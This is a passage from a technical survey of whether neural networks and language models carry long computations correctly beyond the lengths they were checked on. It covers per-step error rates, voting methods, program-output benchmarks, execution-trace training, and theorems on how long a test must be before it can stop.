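Researchers can combine a network's answers to the easier parts of a harder problem instead of asking it to answer the whole problem directly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, did this with addition, finding routes through connected rooms, and finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. Networks trained on the combined answers learned to solve the larger problems directly. Training on the network's own direct answers brought little or no improvement on addition and routes, which fits the collapse Lee and colleagues saw in ordinary addition without filters.

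The parts of a combined route have to be very reliable. If a network gets each room right 79.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a combined route through 13 rooms right only about 5% of the time. At 99.4% per room, the figure is about 92%. After 12 rounds, networks that started at 79.9% per room averaged 19.4% accuracy on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, and those that started at 99.4% averaged 80.9%.

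Joining correct partial sums can also give a wrong answer. To add 1160 and 2245, the method adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins the results into 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the left block. When Shin and colleagues removed such cases from the training data, progress resumed, and the network even solved sums with carries between blocks. It had probably learned to carry from examples where the carry stayed within a block.

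But filtering didn't work as well for runs of symbols. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, while the longest run in either part is four. The method can never correctly label a run longer than those in its parts, so filtering out the wrong labels removes every example of such runs. The network had high accuracy overall, but its accuracy was close to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than the longest in either part. The researchers found this gap because they knew which cases the labels left out.

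### Borrowing length from a related task

Sometimes people have correct answers to long problems of a related kind. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on addition with up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks with up to 32 digits. One was to add each column and ignore the carries, which turns 29 + 57 into 76 instead of 86. The other was to mark where the carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but many of those trained on all three tasks could add longer numbers, often up to about 32 digits.

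Addition did not improve at greater lengths when the additional task was to copy the first of the two numbers, so training on long inputs was not enough by itself. In arithmetic, networks that showed transfer tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks, which suggests that they reused part of the computation. Transfer was weaker with no positional encoding (NoPE) than with RoPE, although RoPE had done worse than NoPE in the comparisons by Kazemnejad, Faria and Nevermann and their co-authors.

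The improvement was unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of tasks, on the same data with different seeds, and some generalized much better than others. Accuracy on problems of 17 to 32 digits also fluctuated during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Beyond 32 digits, where none of the tasks had training examples, accuracy remained low. Transfer worked best when the longer task was at most about twice as long as the main one.

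This approach could help when people can check a related task at lengths where they can't check the main one. They would still need to know that the two tasks are related in the right way, and to pick a good network without correct answers to the longer problems.

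## How far do current language models carry out a long computation correctly?

Most of the networks described so far were small, and each was trained for one task. Large language models can follow a procedure described in the prompt, so researchers can give them a long computation and count how many steps they complete before the first mistake. This number depends on how often single steps go wrong and on whether mistakes occur evenly across the steps or cluster in a few places.

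### How small error rates limit long computations

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors on different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length H as the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

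H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The horizon grows about tenfold when the error rate falls tenfold. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a small gain in step accuracy, which hardly shows on a short test, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. But a supervisor who can't check the result will usually want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%, and the horizon at 99% is about 69 times shorter than at 50%. Even a 50% chance of completing the loop with 10^30 passes requires an error rate below one in 10^30.

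This horizon is measured in steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that it differs from the better-known time horizon from the evaluation organization METR, which is based on how long whole tasks take a person.

The formula assumes that models never correct themselves, which is close to what researchers have observed. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested language models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps and found that they rarely recovered after giving a wrong answer. Average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which is a less safe assumption.

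### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested step accuracy with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "grape" for −30, the total after both words is −18.

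Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion weights had to do this task without writing any steps. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 95% per turn would reach that point after about as many turns, so Qwen3-32B, which started near 100%, must have become less accurate as the task went on.

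Long inputs or the model's own earlier mistakes could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, and another mistake may be the likely continuation of a record full of them.

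The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which have learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely continuations. The chat format also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model work on each turn afresh. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

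In a further test, researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and could complete only 98 steps in a row with a 99% success rate.

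These results are from 2025, and newer models probably do better. The task is also easier than its length suggests, because a model can add a list of numbers in groups and in any order, whereas each pass of the scrambling loop needs the result of the one before. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to split up in this way. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, but written reasoning again helped substantially.

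### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones, and giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a fundamental weakness in reasoning models.

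A constant error rate would produce much the same pattern. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). The model is no worse at any single move, although it looks as if it has stopped understanding the puzzle. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a similar calculation for single tokens, but warns against treating the result as inevitable, since models can notice their limits and adapt.

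Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then failed in execution. This would also explain why the algorithm didn't help. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) see further evidence in the finding that the same models could write a Python function that prints the complete solution.

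The other disputed puzzle is River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The *Comment* pointed out that puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) agrees that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to smaller puzzles and replied that models mostly failed on those with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

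Accumulated slips do not explain that failure well. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 11 moves without error about 99% of the time. Either the models were far less accurate on each move in this puzzle, or they could not find the right moves. So the distinction between planning and execution accounts well for the Tower of Hanoi results but not for the River Crossing results.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If a model knows the algorithm and only makes mistakes in carrying it out, it can write a program and let a computer run it. This works for 4,095 moves but not for 10^30 passes.

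### When mistakes cluster on a few steps

If earlier mistakes cause later ones, one remedy is to hide the earlier ones from the model. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the solution strategy and current position of a puzzle and asked for one move and the resulting position, using a fresh call for each move. On most models this worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. At such rates, taking the most common of several answers removes nearly all the mistakes.

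Voting was much less successful in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers on a single row of cells swap sides. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The models were almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. In the hardest positions, o4-mini typically left out one checker when it wrote down a long row of red ones.

Suppose a model errs on about 0.3% of steps in a 195-step puzzle. If errors are equally likely at every step, taking the majority of three answers at each step raises the chance of a perfect solution from about 55% to more than 99%. If instead the model is always right on 194 steps and gives the same wrong answer on the remaining step 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong on that step 65% of the time, and adding more votes makes this worse. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a supervisor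 who knows only that rate can't tell them apart.

With 11 checkers of each colour, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%, but with 12 the success rate with voting was only 16%. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, accepts a move if repeated answers all agree. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the one before. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves already made and picks the most common next move among the rest. Looking ahead may help because a mistake that seems plausible in isolation can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and a step that is hard at the start of a prediction can be easier in the middle. LEAD solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% of those with 13.

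This improvement takes many tokens. For 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million per solution, or roughly 36,000 per move. LEAD can also accept a mistake that all the repeated answers share. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers of each colour, this happened so often that the researchers had to increase the number of answers per step to 70. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so combining several models might work better than asking one model many times.

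### A scrambling computation without a shortcut

The puzzles have simple strategies, but the loop in our running example scrambles a number in a way that nobody can summarize. MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit number through 64 rounds of mixing, comes close to this. Its design makes the result impossible to guess without working through the rounds. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 in 196 steps. The model had to call small arithmetic tools in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next.

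With one provider, 34 runs produced a result. Of these, 21 were correct to the last bit, and the 13 wrong results looked just like the correct ones. If errors were independent, that success rate would mean an accuracy of about 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs produced no result, because the model looped or stopped early or because the researchers aborted the run during development.

The correct runs show that a model can carry exact values through a long chain of dependent steps. The model needed its earlier reasoning in its context, and its success rate collapsed when the software removed that reasoning, whereas deleting earlier reasoning may have helped in Sinha and colleagues' task. The model also made systematic mistakes. In seven long runs, all of which failed, it jumped from round 39 straight to round 48.

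In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic tools with further calls to the same model and took the majority of three answers. The models could then compute the whole function without an exact calculator. When a run failed, it was nearly always because the main model had carried over a number wrongly, not because the arithmetic was wrong.

### Predicting what real programs print

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the procedure. Program-output benchmarks give a model only source code and an input, and ask for the output. The best known, CRUXEval (2024), has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Later benchmarks added intermediate values, other programming languages and more realistic code, but *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) notes that they mostly use single functions or short extracts.

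*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a more demanding test from October 2026, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same program, and models must predict the output of both without running code. For the longer run, they must also give the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends. For example, one program loops five times on a short input and prints 9. On a longer input, it loops 1,002 times and prints 251502, and its running count halfway through is 63250.

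| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
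| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made the largest difference, raising overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. But all four models with reasoning did worse on long runs than on short ones, and even worse on the intermediate values. In 1,372 comparisons on Python programs, 339 of their answers changed from right to wrong when the longer input replaced the shorter one, and 26 changed from wrong to right.

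These scores can't be used to infer an error rate per step because, as the researchers caution, they did not isolate the effect of length. A different input can also send a program down other branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about intermediate values use altered source code and require several values at once in a set format. When the researchers compared predictions for the same type of question and accounted for the memory each program used, they found no clear evidence that longer runs alone led to more errors.

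The scores on long runs are much too high to fit a constant error rate per loop pass. At a constant rate, a model with a 93% chance of getting five passes right would have less than one chance in a million of getting 1,002 right. The models may often have recognized the algorithm or found a formula that replaces the loop, but we can't tell from the benchmark which method they used. This matters for uncheckable programs because a model that relies on such formulas could do well on many long runs and still fail on a loop that has no formula.

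All the models failed almost every question in one group of cases, which ran a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, all of them about final outputs, and the other six settings got none right. Answers had to match character for character, but ignoring stray spaces would have added only five correct ones. The result shows that a model can score well on average and still fail almost every time on one kind of program, though a single routine is too little evidence to judge how models handle library code in general.

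The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hint on 12 difficult programs, in the form of a true statement about how the values in each program develop. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the hint and 24 without it. In a second version of the test, the hint made no difference. As in the Tower of Hanoi, having the rule was not enough for the model to carry it out correctly. Some answers stated the rule correctly and then made mistakes in arithmetic or copying.

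GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer the strongest model, so these scores may understate what the best models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, can now do. *Era by Eon* (2026) gives limited evidence of the progress since GPT-5.6 Sol. On 27 questions that require computation, GPT-6 Astra got 8 right without running code, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 1. When they could run code, in a different agent program, GPT-6 Astra got 24 right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 22. Each model tried each question only once in each program, but both did much better when they could run code.

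Newer models still do worse on longer chains of steps in a related task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for three-dimensional simulations in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The decline was smallest when the same model worked inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, so the software around a model also affects how well it handles long chains. Writing a simulation is a different skill from predicting a program's output, though, so the comparison is loose.

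### Training models on execution traces

Language models learn about programs mostly from their text, which rarely includes what happens when the programs run. In 2025, Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model also trained on execution traces, which record each line a program runs and the values of its variables at that point. The data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Nye and colleagues trained a model in a similar way in 2021 on a far smaller scale.

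*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on the model, compares smaller versions with 8 billion weights. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the score was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. Adding recordings of an AI agent working on software raised the score to 22.1%. So a model can become much better at predicting what short programs do without becoming better at software work, at least at this size.

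The full model got 87.7% of the CRUXEval outputs right when it wrote a trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens. With reasoning, it also judged correctly whether a program ever stops for about 94% of 230 small programs, half of which do. Running a program can't settle this question if the program never stops. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, did equally well. The answers were already known from the collections the programs came from, and Meta's researchers caution that real software is much larger.

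*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the model's traces go wrong. Some became so long that the model ran out of room before the end. On CRUXEval, text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the other failures. Rahmani then nested simple text functions inside one another. The model got single functions right 95.3% of the time, so if errors were independent it should have got five nested functions right 79% of the time, but it did so only 25% of the time. With numbers, lists and other types of data, it got all the five-function examples right, although there were only ten for each type.

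Rahmani attributes the trouble with text to how language models divide it into tokens. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but that token doesn't occur in "a-.-.b", because the tokenizer groups the characters differently there. A model splitting the string at "-." may therefore fail to find it. Each change to a string can also change how the tokenizer divides the rest, so a model may be accurate on single functions and still fail when it combines them.

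In another experiment, programs rearranged the values of five variables up to 128 times. The model had to write each line of the program before giving the new values, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. It usually went wrong by writing a line other than the next one. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 lines. Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern in the parity task, where networks could apply the rule but could not reliably find the bit to apply it to.

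Ordinary software could supply the next line with almost no computation if the program had no branches. In a program with branches, the next line depends on the current values of the variables, so the software would have to either use the values the model had just predicted without checking them, or run the program itself.

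## How much checking would be enough?

Testing a network at greater and greater lengths could stop if every possible mistake had to appear by some fixed length. For several kinds of rules, computer scientists have worked out whether such a length exists and whether it can be calculated.

### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call this length the length complexity. Suppose that the right answers follow some rule of size at most c, and that the network has also learned a rule of size at most c. There are only finitely many rules of that size, and any two different ones must disagree on some input. The length complexity is

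N(c) = max { length of the shortest x with f(x) ≠ g(x) }

where the maximum covers all pairs of different rules f and g of size at most c. If the network is right on every input up to length N(c), it is right on every input. If people check less than that, two different rules may fit all the answers they have, and no learning method can tell which is correct.

For finite automata with c states, Chen and colleagues give a length complexity of at most 2c − 2. The parity automaton has two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. There are seven such strings, counting the empty string, and any two-state automaton that is right on all seven computes parity at every length. The bound doesn't apply to the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on parity, because a transformer can learn many rules that no two-state automaton can carry out.

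### Programs that count

To apply this idea to transformers, we need a description of the rules they can learn and a measure of each rule's size. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Programs in C-RASP, a variant from 2024, can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

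Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that recognizes correctly nested brackets with at most four open at once. If a stands for an opening bracket, b for a closing one and #a for the number of a's so far, the program amounts to three lines:

1. within := 0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4
2. always := "within" has been true at every position so far
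3. accept := always and #a = #b

For aabb, the difference #a − #b after each letter is 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. For abba it is 1, 0, −1, 0, and the program rejects because of the −1. The line for "always" also uses a count, since it requires that "within" has never been false, meaning the number of positions where it was false is zero. Counting the results of an earlier count takes a second layer, both in the program and in a transformer that carries it out.

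Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, first proposed that such programs predict length generalization. Their conjecture concerns transformers trained to nearly perfect accuracy, and it uses RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP. It predicts that a network will probably stay correct on longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- one transformer can do the task at every length;
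- a simple RASP-L program describes how;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

In one of their tasks, counting, a network receives 2 and 5 and has to write 2 3 4 5. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols did this almost perfectly at length 150. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the conjecture also fits sorting and finding the most common symbol, which have RASP-L programs and are learned well by transformers. Nobody knew of such programs for ordinary addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers trained on these tasks failed at longer lengths.

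Zhou and colleagues offered the conjecture as a tool for prediction. They didn't claim that trained networks run these programs, and they didn't expect perfect accuracy at all lengths. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations, so training may not easily find a short program for a task even when one exists. Results on sorting support this caution, since Gatmiry and colleagues found that some seeds produce networks that sort short lists perfectly but fail on long ones.

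### A guarantee without a number

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest possible complexity score. The score combines the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. If a C-RASP program describes the task, then for every n above some threshold N₀, any transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs up to length n, twice the length covered by the answers it was given.

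The proof works by elimination. The complexity scores stay below a fixed limit, so the learner only ever chooses among finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong answer at some length, and once n/2 passes the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no such solution. In the transformers their theorem covers, at most a constant multiple of log N bits of information can pass from the first N symbols of an input to the rest. Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers both require far more. The theorem concerns networks with absolute positional encodings or none, so it doesn't conflict with the success of Abacus embeddings on 100-digit sums.

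For 17 simple sets of strings, Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The networks generalized to the longer strings only for the 13 sets with programs.

The learner will eventually have a correct rule, but the theorem gives no value for N₀. A supervisor who has checked everything up to length 1,000 would still not know whether that was enough.

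### When the length can be calculated

Chen and colleagues showed that a computable bound on N(c) exists exactly when a program can always decide whether two rules are equivalent, that is, whether they give the same answers on all inputs. Given such a bound, a program can decide equivalence by comparing the two rules on every input up to the bound for their sizes. Conversely, a program that can decide equivalence can find every pair of non-equivalent rules up to size c and search for the shortest input on which each pair differs. Every search ends, and the longest input found gives N(c).

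Context-free grammars describe nested structures, such as the syntax of programming languages. For these grammars, N(c) is finite for every c, but no program can compute an upper bound on it for every c, because no program can decide in general whether two grammars describe the same strings.

The simplest C-RASP programs are much easier to handle. Chen and colleagues studied one-layer programs that read n symbols and check whether

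a·(number of 1s) − b·n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value. Here, checking lengths up to some multiple of T² is enough. For example, the rules "more than 49/99 of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 50/101 of the symbols are 1s" agree on every string of up to 100 symbols and first differ at 101. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with K conditions in the first layer, the sufficient length grows like T raised to a multiple of K.

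### Two layers and Hilbert's tenth problem

Chen and colleagues left open whether the length that people would have to check has a computable bound for two-layer programs in general. Yang and colleagues proved that it has none, so this length grows faster with program size than any function a computer can calculate.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues turn any polynomial equation into a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution.

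They first break the equation into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. The value of a variable is the number of times its letter occurs in the string. A program can check an addition directly, by comparing #x + #y with #z. To check a multiplication, it requires a particular pattern. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces, where the capitals are extra marker letters. The program checks that y and Y alternate, that at each y the z's outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and that at each Y the two are equal. Each block must therefore contain as many z's as there are x's. Since there is one block for each y, the total number of z's is the product. The complete string contains one piece for each step of the equation, and the program also checks that every variable has the same value in all the pieces.

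If the equation has no solution, this program rejects every string, so it is equivalent to the rule "reject everything". Anyone who could calculate how far to compare the two rules could therefore decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution, which Matiyasevich's result rules out.

The equation x² − 61y² = 1 shows how badly testing can mislead. Its smallest solution with y above 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A short C-RASP program can accept only encodings of such solutions, but in any string it accepts, the part that encodes x·x alone has more than 6 × 10^18 letters. A machine that read a billion letters a second would need almost 200 years to read that part. The program therefore rejects every string anyone could feasibly test, and a network that had learned to reject everything would get a perfect score despite having the wrong rule.

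Mathematicians can find this solution without testing any strings, because they have a method for equations of this form. The theorem rules out a method that works for all equations. It also limits what people can learn by inspection, since no general procedure can determine from a two-layer program's full text whether it ever accepts anything.

Earlier positive results avoid this obstacle by excluding some programs. The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues studied cannot contain fixed constants such as the 4 in the bracket program. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) calculated sufficient lengths for certain one- and two-layer transformers, assuming that the steps between attention layers never greatly magnify a small change in a network's internal values. The program for equations needs exact tests, in which one different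 letter among billions changes the answer. Yang and colleagues think this is why the two results are compatible.

Izzo and colleagues' proof replaces each long input with a shorter one on which the network behaves almost identically, so a large error on long inputs would already have appeared on short ones. They also trained small transformers on simple tasks such as comparing how often two symbols occur. As the test inputs got longer, the error rose and then levelled off, at a lower value when the training inputs had been longer.

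### Networks that round their numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so real networks round them. The transformers that match C-RASP round everywhere except inside attention, so they can average over any number of positions. If a network also rounds its attention weights, very small weights become zero. It can then count only up to some threshold, so it can't decide at every length whether a string has more a's than b's.

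This loss of ability makes a bound possible. Yang and colleagues proved that, for these fixed-precision transformers, the length complexity is exponential in the size of the network, and that no much smaller bound would work. For example, a network that accepts only strings with at least 2^40 a's needs only about 40 bits for that threshold, but no string shorter than about a trillion letters can distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

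There are 2^100 strings of 100 letters over a two-letter alphabet, so even a modest length leaves a huge number to check. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of examples that suffice from doubly exponential to exponential in program size. Their result covers one-layer C-RASP programs and programs that match fixed-precision transformers. They proved that two different programs always disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated a million times", so a learner needs only strings of this kind.

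This result may also explain an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. No C-RASP program computes parity for all strings, but one can do so for strings with at most 50 a's by checking for each even count from 0 to 50. Transformers nevertheless fail to generalize on this task. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program gets longer as the limit rises, so the number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially. A program that checks whether a string has more than 50 a's needs to store only one number, and transformers learn this task well. The explanation is tentative because the result is an upper bound, and fewer examples might be enough for parity too.

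### Longer examples or more examples

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn calculated how the number and length of training examples trade off for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. As a trained network and a correct one read the same string, a simple machine can track whether their outputs have differed. This machine never returns to a state it has left. If it can change state at most C times, then two networks that agree on all strings up to length C agree on all strings.

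People can rarely check every string, so Henry and colleagues also considered random samples. Suppose a network fits N random strings of up to K letters, from an alphabet of s letters. With high probability, its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

ρB / (N · a_C(K)), where a_C(K) = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

Here ρ is s/(s − 1), B grows with the size of the networks and the level of confidence required, and Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. Until the machine reaches a final state, each letter has at least a 1/s chance of advancing it. So a_C(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a string of K letters takes the machine to a final state. Strings that don't reach one may be little evidence of how the network behaves on much longer strings.

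With two letters and C = 15, a_C(K) is the chance of at least 15 heads in K tosses of a fair coin. The table shows how many strings give the same error bound as 1,000 strings at K = 30.

| Training length K | a_C(K) | Strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00003 | 18.75 million |
| 20 | 0.021 | about 27,700 |
| 30 | 0.572 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 0.99998 | 572 |

Increasing the length of the strings from 15 letters to 30 cuts the number needed about 18,700-fold. Going from 30 to 60 cuts it by less than half, so the total number of letters rises slightly. Below 15 letters, a_C(K) is zero, and the theorem gives no assurance however many examples there are. If checking an answer takes about the same effort per letter at every length, people with limited resources may do better to check fewer, longer cases.

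Henry and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained transformers in the ordinary way and kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy. In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. On strings five times as long as those in training, using longer training strings often helped much more than adding examples. More complex tasks required longer training strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bound suggests.

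### From the theorems to real training

The value C = 15 is only an illustration. Henry and colleagues proved that any general value for C must grow at least in proportion to how many different numbers the network's arithmetic can represent. For 32-bit numbers that is about four billion, so the theorem can't yet provide a practical test length for an ordinary network. They say the theorem is meant to predict the shape of the trade-off.

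None of these theorems describes gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that real training uses. Chen and colleagues assume a learner that always finds the simplest rule that fits, and Huang and colleagues assume something similar. Henry and colleagues consider one learner that tries random weights until it fits every example and another that may return any network that fits. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees for C-RASP and for an extension that allows growing vocabularies rest on idealized learning models. Real training can miss a simple rule that would have worked, or find a correct one from much shorter inputs than the worst case requires.

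The impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection because it holds even for a perfect learner that receives every string up to the chosen length. But it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is wrong or that addition needs impossibly long tests. It also assumes attention computed without rounding, which no physical computer can provide at unlimited length. The exponential bound applies to hardware with fixed precision, although checking up to that bound may be just as impractical.

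Henry and colleagues bound the average error over random strings, so a predictor could satisfy this bound and still fail on rare inputs, such as the long carries where Price and colleagues found failures. The theorem extends to some other distributions, but only if short and long inputs are related. Izzo and colleagues point out that if some symbols occur only in long inputs, no amount of training on short inputs can guarantee anything about those symbols.

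All the guarantees also require the right answers to follow a rule of the assumed kind and size. We can therefore state Christiano's exception for simple functions more exactly: a finite check can be enough if we know that both the true rule and the learned one are simple. A test score doesn't show that they are. For the loop that scrambles a number 10^30 times, no known program with a fixed number of layers gives the output, so these theorems don't give a length at which we could stop checking a network's direct answers.

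## Do language models trained on easy questions answer hard ones correctly?

The theorems about length apply to tasks with an exact rule, such as comparing how often two symbols occur. Nobody can write a short program that answers college physics questions, and a physics question can be hard without being long. Researchers therefore test easy-to-hard generalization on such questions by training a language model on easy ones and scoring it on harder ones. The best-known experiments are from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's.

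### Easy questions as training data

Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, as well as Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. They used four public collections of questions and measured hardness in seven ways:

- the school grade or education level of the question;
- an expert's difficulty rating;
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating;
- the number of words in the question;
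- the length of the answer;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- how much trouble smaller language models have with the question.

The models did worse on harder questions by nearly all of these measures. But the measures were only weakly correlated, so a question can be hard by one and easy by another.

The researchers trained the models in three ways. They put up to ten solved examples in the prompt, fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, or adjusted a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 examples. To compare easy with hard training data, they calculated the supervision gap recovered:

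(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

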